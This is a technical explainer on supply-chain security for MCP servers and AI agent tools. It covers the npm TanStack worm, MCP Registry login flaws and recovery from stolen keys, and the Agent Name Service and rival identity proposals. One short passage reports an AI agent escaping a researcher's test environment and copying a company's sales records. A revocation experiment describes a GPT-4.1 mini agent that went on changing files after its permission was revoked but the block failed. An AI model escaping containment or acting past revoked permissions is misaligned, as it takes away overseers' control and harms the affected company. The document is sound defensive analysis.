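The number of infections from this package was almost certainly much lower. The download figure covers all versions, and projects with a lockfile would have kept fetching the older, clean version they had already chosen. It also counts repeated downloads by the same build systems. Snyk notes that Bun, an alternative to npm, does not run packages' installation scripts by default, so it would not have run the malware straight away. npm may also have removed this package's files early in the removal period, which would shorten the window to as little as 173 minutes.

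Other factors would raise the estimate. The attack happened on a Monday during American working hours, when downloads were probably above average. The calculation also leaves out the other 41 packages and everything the worm infected later. Linsley planned to ask npm how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

Detection took less than a tenth of the window, so a perfect log monitor would have shortened the window by at most 26 minutes unless it also sped up the response. Almost three quarters of the window passed after TanStack had asked npm for help. If the maintainers had been able to block downloads themselves when they began responding at about 20:00, the window would have been 40 minutes. A registry could let publishers block downloads temporarily, and its staff could lift the block if a hijacker used it to disrupt genuine releases.

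These figures measure only how long npm offered the files. A victim with a copy in Claude Code's settings remained exposed until somebody removed it.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Clients can avoid most of the window by refusing releases less than a few days old. npm removed all 84 malicious TanStack versions in under five hours, so a one-day wait would have protected anyone installing from npm. In Santos-Grueiro's test, a one-day wait also kept out most of the malicious releases. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies.

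A waiting period gives security researchers time to find malware even if no ordinary user installs the release. Security firms scan new packages without waiting for victims to report a problem, and the scanners flagged the malicious TanStack versions within minutes. Carlini also described how to download and inspect a package without running its installation scripts. The TanStack case suggests that if every client waited three days, the malware would probably not take three days longer to discover.

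However, the waiting period helps only if scanning catches the malware before the wait ends. Linsley noted that the attackers had reused a published script, comments included, which made their code easier to recognise. Better-disguised malware, or malware that does nothing suspicious for a week, could go undetected until the wait is over. The backdoored BoltDB lookalike stayed on Go's mirror for more than three years, so no practical waiting period would have helped.

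Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so GitHub exempts security updates from Dependabot's wait. A tool registry with a similar exemption could not let publishers decide which of their releases are urgent, because someone who had hijacked Alice's account would mark the malicious release as a security fix. The registry's staff or an independent security team would have to confirm that the fix was real.

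The wait would help agents most when an application starts a local MCP server by fetching its newest version from npm or PyPI. The application could instead choose the newest version that is at least three days old, using the release time recorded by the registry or a log. This would not work for a remote server, because the client cannot choose the server's version.

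## The official MCP Registry: stolen keys, hijacked accounts and takedowns

npm ended its part in the TanStack attack by deleting the malicious files from its own servers. The official MCP Registry can't do that, because it holds no code. The registry is still in preview, so its maintainers may change how it works or even reset its data. But other registries and marketplaces copy its entries, and a thief who publishes there under Alice's name can reach their users too.

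### Four ways to prove a name

Each entry gives a server's name, version and description, its package location or remote address, and instructions for running it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers can't change a published version's details, so they have to make corrections under a new version number.

Alice has to log in before she can publish, and the method she uses determines which names she can publish under. Model Context Protocol's authentication guide describes four methods:

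| Method | Example of a name | What the publisher proves | How to shut out a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | io.github.alice/weather-server | Control of the GitHub account | Recover the account and cancel its tokens |
| GitHub Actions token | io.github.alice/weather-server | That a workflow is running in the account's repository | Secure the repositories and their workflows |
| Key in a DNS record | com.example/weather-server | Possession of the private key that matches a public key in the domain's DNS records | Delete the record |
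| Key in a file on the domain | com.example/weather-server | Possession of the private key that matches a public key in a file on the website | Delete the key from the file |

The third method uses a short text record that a domain's owner publishes through DNS, the system that translates domain names into server addresses. To log in with a key, Alice's publishing program signs the current time. The registry then fetches the public keys from her domain and uses them to check the signature.

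The registry then issues a short-lived token that lets her publish. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Registry* (2026) reports that the token for a GitHub login lasts five minutes. A thief who steals only that token has little time to use it, but one with the key or the GitHub account can keep requesting new tokens.

The registry also checks that the package belongs with the entry. For a container image, it looks for a label with the server's name. According to the advisory, versions of the registry's software before 1.7.9 accepted the entry without checking the label if Docker Hub rejected the registry's request for exceeding the rate limit. Docker Hub allowed 100 anonymous requests every six hours, and an attacker could have used them up in about 33 seconds. The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity because attackers could only attach someone else's image to an entry under their own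 name, and could not alter the image.

The registry used to require a remote server's address to match the publisher's namespace, but Model Context Protocol's *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (2025) dropped that rule in November 2025. Both genuine and forged entries for com.example/weather-server can therefore point to a server on a cloud provider's domain.

### No transparency log or key history

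The registry has no transparency log. The published outline of its code lists a PostgreSQL database and components for logging in and checking entries, but nothing that builds a Merkle tree or signs checkpoints. Anyone can read the entries through a public interface, but readers must trust that the database is complete and that nobody has altered it.

The registry's maintainers can download a stored entry, change anything except the server's name and upload it again, according to the Model Context Protocol's instructions for administrators. They may need to do this to remove unlawful text. But the ban on changing a published version therefore applies only to publishers, and outsiders can't verify whether the maintainers, or an intruder with their access, have changed an entry.

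The registry has no public history of keys either. It looks up a domain's current keys whenever somebody logs in, and its public record of a release includes the time but not the key or login method. If someone steals Alice's key, she can't look up what the thief published with it. She would have to ask the maintainers, who may have private server records that would help.

The documentation doesn't mention any alerts for owners. Alice could write a small program that requests the latest changes every hour and emails her about any under com.example. That would expose a thief who published openly with her key, but not an intruder who had taken over the registry and hid the forged entry from her.

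In 2025, a member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET packages, asked in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* whether the MCP Registry would publish a log of deletions. No design for one existed at the time. The MCP Registry's list of recent changes now includes deleted entries, so it partly serves as a deletion log, but it provides no proofs.

### Recovering from a stolen DNS key

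Suppose Alice publishes com.example/weather-server with key K1, whose public half is in a DNS record for example.com. On Monday a thief copies the private half from her laptop, and on Tuesday the thief uses it to log in and publish version 1.3.0. The thief can't change her npm package, so the new entry points to a package or remote server that the thief controls. The registry's check on npm packages doesn't prevent this, because the thief can write Alice's server name into the malicious package.

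Alice discovers the release, creates a new key, K2, and adds a record for it. She can now log in with K2, but if she leaves the old record in place, the thief can still log in with K1, because the registry tries every valid key in the domain's records.

The authentication guide contradicts itself about leftover records. One passage warns that the registry will try a leftover record first and reject the login. Another says that the registry tries all the keys, so a leftover one doesn't affect the owner's login. The registry's code from September 2025, documented in pkg.go.dev's *auth* (2025), already checked each signature against a list of keys, which supports the second passage. Alice therefore gets no error to alert her that the stolen key still works. The guide also advises removing retired records "when they are no longer needed", which makes an urgent security step sound routine.

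A safer recovery would go like this:

1. Alice deletes K1's DNS record. If she also published K1 in a file on her website, she removes it there too. She looks for keys she doesn't recognise, since a thief who got into her DNS account could have added one.
2. She waits for saved copies of the old record to expire.
3. She compares the registry's list of releases with her own.
4. She sets the status of 1.3.0 to "deleted" and adds a message explaining why.
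5. She publishes a clean version, 1.3.1.
6. If 1.3.0 points to a package, she reports it to npm or whichever service hosts it.

The wait in step 2 depends on her DNS settings. If they let other computers save the record for an hour, and the registry's token for a DNS login also lasts five minutes, the thief could keep publishing for up to 65 minutes after she deletes the record.

Step 4 relies on a feature from February 2026. Publishers can mark one version, or all versions, as active, deprecated or deleted, according to a copy of the registry's code on GitCode (2026). Anyone with permission to publish under the name can make and reverse these changes. A thief who still had access could therefore mark Alice's genuine releases as deleted and make 1.3.0 active again, which would also erase her message. She may want to delete 1.3.0 immediately, but she should check its status again after the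 wait. The registry shows only the time of the last status change, so people looking at the entry later could not reconstruct the earlier changes.

Removing K1 does not affect 1.3.0, because a key in the MCP Registry signs only the time at login, never a release. In The Update Framework, a registry that replaces a publisher's delegated key also cancels everything the old key signed. Alice therefore avoids OpenAI's problem of disabling genuine releases by revoking a key, but she has to find and withdraw each forged release herself.

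A publisher might not realise that she can delete or unpublish her server. The code has supported this since February, but the registry's FAQ still states that publishers can't do it. A publisher who believed the FAQ would wait for the maintainers to act.

Alice would need the maintainers' help if the thief had instead hijacked her GitHub account and locked her out. The FAQ's instructions are to report a malicious server to the service that hosts the package, then open a GitHub issue with a title that starts "Abuse report:". She would have to open the issue from another GitHub account and convince the maintainers that she is the real owner. The registry's moderation policy covers removals and appeals, but it doesn't mention freezing a namespace during an ownership dispute.

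### Known ways to take over a name

In May 2026 the registry's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-44428, that let whoever controlled one registry reuse a publisher's login at another without stealing a key or password. When a workflow asks GitHub for an OIDC token, it names the service the token is for, so that other services will refuse it. But Alice's publishing program gave the same name, mcp-registry, for every registry running the MCP Registry software. If she published to a company's private copy, whoever controlled that copy could use her token, until it expired, to publish to the official registry as io.github.alice.

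The GitHub Advisory Database entry *MCP Registry's GitHub OIDC tokens are replayable across registry deployments* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity and lists version 1.7.6 as the fix. An attack also required Alice to publish to a second registry that was malicious or compromised. That was probably rare, since the project doesn't support running its software privately. But an attack would have been hard to notice, because the token was genuine and the login to the official registry would have looked normal.

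GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists four published flaws in the registry's software, including this one and the container check flaw. Another let a publisher plant malicious code in the registry's web catalogue.

Ordinary members of a GitHub organisation could once publish under its name and overwrite its listings, so a thief needed only one member's account. The registry now lets only the organisation's owners do this. It can't check ownership through the usual interactive login, so owners have to publish through GitHub Actions or with a personal access token, a long-lived credential that a thief could copy. The token doesn't need access to the organisation's code, so an owner can limit what a thief could do with it.

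GitHub Actions may leave a way around the new rule. According to the advisory on reused tokens, the registry reads the repository owner's name from the GitHub token and grants permission for everything under that name. If it still does, a workflow in any of an organisation's repositories can publish any of the organisation's servers, so an ordinary member who can add a workflow to a minor repository would have almost as much power as before the rule. npm is stricter and links each package to a particular repository and workflow, which is why the TanStack attackers could publish packages from only one of the project's repositories.

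Relying on the owner's name also helps strangers who claim an abandoned GitHub name. GitHub gives each account a permanent number, but the registry's September 2025 code read only the name from a workflow's token.

npm had a similar flaw in trusted publishing, which The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes. Suppose Alice told npm to trust the repository alice/weather but never published from it, and later renamed the repository or her account. npm had stored only the name alice/weather. An attacker who could claim that name could create a repository there and publish new versions of her package without stealing anything. The security firm Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages open to this and reported the flaw on 6 June 2026.

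Since October, a new trusted publishing link expires after 48 hours unless the publisher uses it. The first successful release ties the link to the repository's permanent identity, so someone who later claims the same name can't use the link to publish. The MCP Registry could do something similar by recording the account's permanent number at the first release and rejecting later releases from an account with a different number.

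An attack through npm would not show up in the MCP Registry. Alice's entry would still name the older, clean version of her package, but users whose agents fetch the newest version from npm would get the attacker's version.

Domain names can also lapse. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX reports on 15,465 MCP servers listed in five registries, which used 5,095 different hostnames. About 117 of the hostnames (2.3%) no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. If the domain was also a namespace in the official registry, the new owner could add their own DNS key and publish updates under the established name.

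Six hostnames is a small number, and OX, which sells security products, has a reason to draw attention to the problem. But each case is cheap to exploit, and more domains will expire as developers abandon their servers. The registry could check for expired or newly re-registered domains and require a new review before accepting a release from one.

### From the registry to the user's machine

If Alice can't remove the malicious release, the registry's maintainers can. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* covers malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. The maintainers normally set the status to "deleted", and the entry stays readable. They don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities, so a publisher has to withdraw a vulnerable old release herself. The policy warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because the project has few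 moderators and relies mainly on package registries and marketplaces to catch malware.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says that agent applications should use marketplaces or other registries that copy the official registry's entries, rather than use the official registry directly. A takedown therefore has to pass through a second organisation before it can affect users. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that these organisations check for changes about once an hour. It recommends that they keep each server's status up to date, but lets them decide whether to remove deleted servers.

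An operator can easily miss a deletion because the registry's ordinary list leaves out deleted servers, although the list of changes since a given time includes them. A marketplace that only downloads the ordinary list and adds new entries would miss the deletion of 1.3.0.

The "deleted" status also has two meanings. According to the guide for marketplaces, it usually marks spam, malware or illegal content. But publishers can now use it for a server they have renamed or stopped maintaining, and the only explanation is an optional message of up to 500 characters. An agent application that ignored the status would leave malware running, but shutting down every deleted server would break harmless tools. A separate "compromised" status would let applications recognise compromised servers and respond differently, without having to interpret a message. A participant in the 2025 discussion suggested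 a similar "malicious" label for entries that stay in the registry.

Even a perfect marketplace listing affects only people who look at it again. Someone who installed 1.3.0 on Tuesday has a line in their agent's settings that starts the package directly from npm or from a saved copy. The official registry has no record of who they are and no way to tell their application to stop running the package. The last part of the exposure window therefore depends on the agent application and could last for months.

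### Pinned servers that still changed

A company that fixes a server to one approved version may still not know what it is running, because the server's dependencies (the packages it relies on) can change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight. One server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its settings and version number never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its encryption library and the MCP software itself.

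The cause was uvx, which the workstation used to start its MCP servers. The settings pinned the server's version but not the versions of its dependencies. uvx didn't use the project's lockfile when installing the server, so each time it rebuilt the installation, it selected dependency versions from PyPI again. The agent started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from cached copies, and 19 different builds of the same release had accumulated.

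Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two companies' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies from a public registry, at every start or whenever someone reinstalled or rebuilt the server. The sample is small, and Corelight didn't choose it to represent all MCP servers. But the problem comes from the normal behaviour of a common tool, so it is probably widespread.

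In one week, the servers on the workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall. An attacker who hijacked any of the dependencies could have used that access, even if the MCP Registry's entry was genuine and the company had reviewed the server's own code.

Corelight also tested a fix by installing five servers once from lockfiles with hashes, turning off update checks and starting the installed copies directly. The servers started 457 times over two weeks, and their packages never changed.

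Freezing a server this way keeps out later malicious releases, but it also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. Freezing also makes a takedown harder. If a company froze its installation on the Tuesday when Alice's malicious 1.3.0 was current, her clean release on Friday would not replace the malicious one. Companies that freeze servers need a list of what they have installed and someone who regularly checks it against published warnings.

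### Revoking access while an agent is working

Some companies route their agents' tool calls through gateways, which check whether each call is allowed. The company can block a tool or withdraw an agent's permission at the gateway, which is faster than waiting for users to uninstall the tool. But gateways may be using saved permissions, and a message revoking those permissions can get lost, so a gateway may still allow calls that the company has blocked.

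Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it does. They divide a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. The last column applies the same stages to a takedown of Alice's malicious release:

| Stage | In the experiment | In a takedown of version 1.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The login service revokes the permission | The registry marks the release as deleted |
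| C1 | The service queues a signed notice | The change appears in the registry's list of updates |
| C2 | A receiving server acknowledges the notice | A marketplace downloads the change |
| C3 | The receiving server stores the notice | The marketplace updates its own listing |
| C4 | Every gateway confirms that it now blocks the calls | Every agent application refuses to run the release |
| C5 | No blocked call changes anything during a set period | No running copy changes a user's files or accounts |

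They count a revocation as complete only if

C0 holds, and for every gateway g, C4(g) and C5(g) hold.

The first four stages can't establish this, because two revocations can look identical up to C3 even if one notice then reaches every gateway and the other doesn't.

The main experiment used 16 cloud machines. Eight gateways controlled access to files and a database, and two receiving servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers revoked the permission and then sent 225 calls that the gateways should have blocked. When everything worked, the gateways blocked them all. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiving server and its four gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have succeeded. But the four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one changed a file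 or the database.

Liu and colleagues repeated this 30 times on each of two separate sets of machines and got 112 every time, because they had decided in advance which calls would go through the disconnected gateways. The result shows what a lost message can do, but doesn't measure how often messages get lost in practice.

A second experiment used a live agent, running on the model GPT-4.1 mini, that chose its own calls. The researchers gave it ten tasks and revoked its permission just after its first tool call finished, before it saw the result. They ran each task twice with working revocation and twice with the fault:

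| | Working revocation | Notice stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further tool calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all blocked | 344, all allowed |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls after a block, presumably because it soon gave up. When the block failed, it kept working. The agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks, counting the runs without revocation. A more capable agent might make fewer calls, or do more with each one.

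These experiments revoked an agent's permission to use a tool, whereas a takedown withdraws the tool itself. The lesson still applies. A company that blocks Alice's malicious server should request confirmation from each gateway and then check for later activity. The official registry can show only that it changed the server's status. It has no way to collect confirmations from agent applications, and would need to know about all of them to do so. A company with its own gateways has far fewer systems to check.

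The researchers also simulated ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways when a fifth of them didn't receive the notices. With immediate notices and an independent backup route, each gateway allowed an average of 0.9 calls after the revocation. Gateways that regularly checked a log allowed about 51. When half the gateways missed the notices, the backup method exceeded the study's cost limits, while checking the log stayed within them. MCP marketplaces also rely on checking for changes, and they would need to check much more often than once an hour to stop an active attack quickly.

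Revocation can't undo what has already happened. If the agent sent a confidential file to the thief on Wednesday, blocking the tool on Friday doesn't get the file back. The application also has to identify the right server to block. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not between servers. An application that blocked every tool called get_forecast could disable Alice's genuine tool along with the thief's, and the thief could avoid the block by choosing another name. The application should block the package version or the server's address instead.

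### Remote servers change without a release

If Alice runs her weather server remotely, she can change its code at any time without publishing a new version, and so can someone who breaks into her hosting account. OX warns that a remote server can run code that differs completely from its public source code, so reviewing the source doesn't confirm what the server runs.

This removes most of the evidence that the other systems rely on. If a thief changes the server on Tuesday and restores it on Thursday, the registry's entry stays the same, so Alice would see no unexpected release and a transparency log of releases would record nothing. The thief could also behave normally towards most users and attack only one company.

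Withdrawing the entry doesn't stop a remote server either. It keeps new users from finding the server, but agents that already have the address still connect directly. To stop them, someone has to shut down the server, take back the domain or block the address on the users' side. Blocking is easiest for a company with a gateway. Individuals depend on the makers of their agent applications to distribute a blocklist.

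Once Alice regains control, recovery can be quicker than for installed tools because users have no old packages to replace. She repairs one server, and every user's next call goes to the clean version. But the thief may have kept the access tokens that users' agents sent to her server. She has to cancel those tokens, or ask the services that issued them to do so, and tell users what the thief could have seen.

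Alice may not be able to keep both her server's address and her listing if she has lost the namespace for good. In April 2026, a reviewer of a code change by stationeros (2026) explained that a publisher must mark an old entry as deleted before reusing its remote address in a new one. Alice could not do that without access to the old name. She would have to either ask the maintainers to delete the entry or move her server to a new address, which existing users would have to enter by hand.

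## Agent Name Service: a proposed transparency log for agents

The official MCP Registry checks who controls a domain when a publisher logs in, but it keeps no history that outsiders can verify. The proposed Agent Name Service (ANS) would add one. Each version of an agent gets a name based on its operator's domain, and a transparency log records the registration. Operators can also register remote MCP servers this way.

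### From an IETF draft to a Linux Foundation project

In April, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) submitted the design as a draft, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The five authors came from the domain name seller GoDaddy, the software security non-profit OWASP, Cisco and DistributedApps.ai. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF had not endorsed this one. It expired on 15 October 2026.

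ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November, with eleven supporting organisations and a specification in seven documents. The foundation described the specification as formalised, but the project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the documents drafts under active development. These drafts have already changed some of the April rules. For example, Rudra's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the main DNS records now use a format from a separate project, DNS-AID.

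GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the committee that runs the project. After the first election, due within a year, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

### One registration, step by step

Suppose Alice runs version 1.2.0 of her weather server at weather.example.com. Under the April draft, its full name is `ans://v1.2.0.weather.example.com`, and she registers it like this:

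1. Alice sends a registration authority her domain, the version number, the server's address and a new public key. She keeps the private key.
2. The authority asks her to publish a particular value in her DNS records or on her website, which proves that she controls the domain.
3. The authority gets a server certificate for weather.example.com from a public CA, or accepts one she already has.
4. It gets a second certificate, the identity certificate, from a private CA. This one contains the full ANS name, including the version.
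5. It signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log, which adds an AGENT_REGISTERED entry.
6. Alice publishes the DNS records that the authority has drafted for her. One gives the server's protocol and the location of its description, one points to the log entry, and one contains the server certificate's fingerprint.

The identity certificate has to come from a private CA because industry rules don't allow this kind of name in publicly trusted server certificates, so clients need to install that CA's root before they can check the certificate.

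Every change to the software requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry, while the server certificate stays the same. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes an earlier design in which registering a new version immediately revoked the previous identity certificate. The April draft leaves both versions active so that users can switch gradually. As a result, a version with a known security hole keeps a valid identity certificate until Alice revokes the certificate or it expires, which takes seven months in the draft's example.

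The log entry can include a hash of the server's description, but not of its software. If Alice or an intruder changes the code without registering a new version, the entry still looks correct. Courtney and colleagues leave for future work the problem of proving what software a server is running.

### Only the top level consults the log

Clients choose how much to check:

| Level | What the client checks | Consults the log |
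|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate comes from a trusted CA | No |
| Silver | The certificate also matches the fingerprint in DNS | No |
| Gold | The log also contains the registration | Yes |

Silver works only if the domain's owner has turned on DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS records. Without it, the client falls back to the Bronze check. Gold also fails open when the client can't reach the log. The client then relies on the other two checks and records the downgrade, so an attacker who controls the connection can avoid the Gold check by blocking the log, just as attackers could block OCSP queries.

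Alice can avoid the lookup by attaching a receipt from the log to her server's description. Clients can verify the receipt offline. But like any inclusion proof, the receipt stays valid if she later revokes that version, so clients still need the version's current status from the log to detect a revocation.

Even Gold doesn't solve the problem that Courtney and colleagues use to introduce ANS. In their example, a company's payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has set up a fake invoicing agent on a similar-looking domain. Because the attacker controls that domain, they could register the fake agent and pass all three levels. Companies can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies an organisation whatever domains it uses, but this is optional.

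### SCITT: one receipt format for many logs

The receipts follow SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), the IETF's general design for logs of signed statements. Someone signs a statement, such as the test results for a software release, and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. With a shared format, an agent application could check receipts from agent and package registries with the same code.

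The April draft is inconsistent about how closely ANS follows SCITT. It requires the log to operate as a SCITT service, but lists formal SCITT compliance as a future goal. Its example log response also uses a different signature format from SCITT's receipts. The SCITT architecture was unfinished when the ANS draft appeared, and Courtney and colleagues cite revision 22 of it as work in progress.

### What leads to an AGENT_REVOKED entry

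Operators can revoke a version when they retire it or find a serious bug. The registration authority revokes registrations itself if a domain repeatedly fails the ownership check, for instance because it has expired, or if somebody else has taken control of it. The draft describes three ways to notice a change of control:

- The authority repeats the ownership check whenever an operator renews a registration or registers a new version.
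- A program called the Agent Integrity Monitor watches the domain's public registration record for a new owner.
- The authority notices that a different customer is registering a version under a domain that already has an active registration.

In each case, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. Revocation is permanent, so the operator would have to register again.

The integrity monitor also compares the live DNS records and server descriptions with the log, and should detect a DNS change within 24 hours. It can only report problems, not revoke registrations, because otherwise anyone who ran or hijacked a monitor could shut down other people's agents. For the same reason, the authority can't act on a single monitor's report and has to confirm the problem itself.

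If it does, it first adds a suppression entry to the log. Directories that follow the log then stop listing the agent, and the authority can reverse this if the report turns out to be wrong. However, a client that already has the agent's address may never consult a directory again.

### A stolen version key

A thief who copies the private key for Alice's 1.2.0 identity certificate can call other companies' services while posing as her server. The log won't reveal this, because the thief is using a genuine registration and adds no new entry.

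Recovery is fairly simple once Alice discovers the theft, because she still controls her domain. She revokes 1.2.0 and registers 1.2.1 with a new key. The draft sets a target for the private CA's revocation data to show the change within five minutes. But in the draft's connection procedure, only the calling agent consults the log. The receiving service checks the caller's certificate against the private CA, so it must also check for revocation or it will keep accepting the thief until the certificate expires.

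Registering 1.2.1 without revoking 1.2.0 would not help, since both would stay active. The draft's sample revocation request has no field for the date of the theft, so services that Alice's server had called would have to ask her which earlier calls were genuine.

### A hijacked domain account

A thief who gets into the account where Alice manages her domain can pass the ownership check, register version 1.3.0 of the weather server and point the domain to their own machine. They can also get a new server certificate and publish its fingerprint in DNS. A client would then accept the thief's server at Bronze, Silver and Gold.

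The rules on changes of control make this worse. If the thief registers as a new customer, the authority notices the conflict and must revoke Alice's registration. That shuts out the victim, though it would be the right outcome if somebody had bought the domain. If the thief can use Alice's existing customer account, the authority may notice nothing, because the customer is the same and the thief doesn't have to change the domain's registration record.

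The integrity monitor wouldn't help either, because the thief's DNS records match the thief's log entry. Alice would have to watch the log for new registrations under her domain, either by following the full stream of events or by using an alert service similar to GopherWatch. The history of her own registration wouldn't show the thief's, because each registration has a separate ID. The draft doesn't require the authority to warn the previous registrant.

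Monitoring would become harder if ANS grows as planned. Courtney and colleagues want many registration authorities, each able to use its own log. A thief could then register Alice's domain with an authority that has no record of her, and she would have to watch every log to notice.

Alice can regain the name if her domain registrar gives her back the domain. She then registers version 1.4.0, and the same rule forces the authority to revoke the thief's registration. But the two could keep displacing each other while both have access to the domain. The draft leaves disputes to a future paper on governance. If Alice never gets the domain back, she loses the name permanently.

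It would be safer for the authority to suppress both registrations when a new customer appears, and to contact the earlier customer before revoking anything. This would temporarily remove Alice's server from directories, but a thief who controls her domain can already cut off her users.

### A stolen log-signing key

The draft warns that if someone compromises the key that signs the log's checkpoints, no record in the log can be trusted. The attacker could sign a false version of the log and show it only to a chosen victim (a split view). A forged registration would also need the registration authority's signature under the draft's full verification procedure. Hiding a revocation is easier because the attacker only has to leave out the entry. Someone with both the checkpoint key and Alice's stolen version key could therefore keep posing as her to that victim after she revoked the version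 key.

The warning overstates the risk to older records. If someone saved a checkpoint from before the theft, a consistency proof can show whether the entries that checkpoint covered have since changed. A client that has only the thief's checkpoint can't make this comparison.

ANS doesn't require witnesses. Its main protection is publishing root hashes on a public ledger, a shared record whose order and timestamps no single company controls. HOL's *HCS-27 Standard*, which defines the format, lets the log's operator decide how often to publish them and gives every five minutes as an example.

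A thief with the signing key can't rewrite roots already on the ledger, so an auditor could discover the false log by comparing its roots with those on the ledger. But none of the three verification levels includes checking the ledger, so the victim's client would still accept the false checkpoint. Each receipt could include witnesses' signatures, as in Valsorda's key directory.

Replacing the stolen key is also awkward. Clients download the log's public keys from the log's own interface, and the draft doesn't describe a separate offline key for authenticating the replacement, like The Update Framework's root keys.

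When a registration authority revokes its own stolen key, all past signatures made with that key become invalid, including those on genuine registrations. The log already records the order of events, so ANS could instead reject only signatures logged after the theft, as in log-time revocation.

### Code, but no usage figures

Developers can run a registration authority and a log on their own machines using the project's reference code, and libraries are available for Go, Rust and Java. GoDaddy created the repository for its Go reference version in May 2026. By mid-June, the open-source index ecosyste.ms listed two stars, two forks and 14 open issues for the repository. These numbers are small, but they cover only its first six weeks and don't measure use of GoDaddy's own service.

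In a press release reposted by Q92.3 as *GoDaddy and HOL Hashgraph Online Propose Open Standards*, GoDaddy vice-president Courtney said that ANS had been "running in production since November 2025". However, Huang (2025), a co-author of the April draft, called the November launch an alpha release in *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, a Cloud Security Alliance review in June 2026 found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration.

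Another project, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, can now verify ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder passes the conformance tests for another standard for finding agents. Neither GoDaddy nor the Linux Foundation appears to have published the number of registered agents, so it is hard to tell whether anyone relies on ANS for important decisions.

### Other proposals

In October 2026, an AI agent escaped from a researcher's test environment and copied records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. CircleID reports that WorkOS learned whose agent it was only when the researcher came forward. An identity system would have helped only if WorkOS had refused agents that didn't identify themselves.

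DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital, is meant to show who is responsible for an agent. The agent's owner publishes a signed DNS record. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that the responsible party should remain traceable after the key changes or the domain gets a new owner. That would address a weakness of ANS, which treats whoever currently controls the domain as the rightful operator.

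Groundmark, led by the former head of the domain company Tucows, has no central registration authority. Agents sign their requests with a key whose public half is in DNS, and an identity service confirms who operates them and must disclose how it checked. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, has proposed two new types of DNS record that would help clients find agents and get the data needed to verify their keys.

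These three proposals, like ANS, identify running agents. Two of the earlier designs for MCP tools instead protect the tool definitions that a model reads. *ETDI* has publishers sign these definitions, and Assay would check the signatures against Sigstore's log.

| Proposal | What a client could check | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | Which domain registered a version, and when | A domain hijacker can replace the rightful operator |
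| DNSid | Who is responsible for an agent | A responsible owner can still run compromised software |
| Groundmark | Who operates an agent, according to an identity service | Clients have to decide which identity services to trust |
| Verisign's DNS records | Where an agent is and which key it uses | A domain hijacker can change the records |
| *ETDI* | Whether the publisher signed a tool's definition | A thief with the key can sign malicious definitions |
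| Assay | Whether Sigstore's log contains the definition's signature | The check is planned only for the enterprise edition |

Several of these proposals come from companies that sell or manage domain names, which would benefit if every agent needed a domain. That interest may explain why so many of the designs base identity on a domain, even though domains expire and change hands, but it doesn't make the designs bad.

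The IETF has not chosen between the proposals. It held a special session on finding agents in July 2026, and in August participants began discussing a charter for a working group. The session had not yet led to a working group when Domain Brief described the talks.
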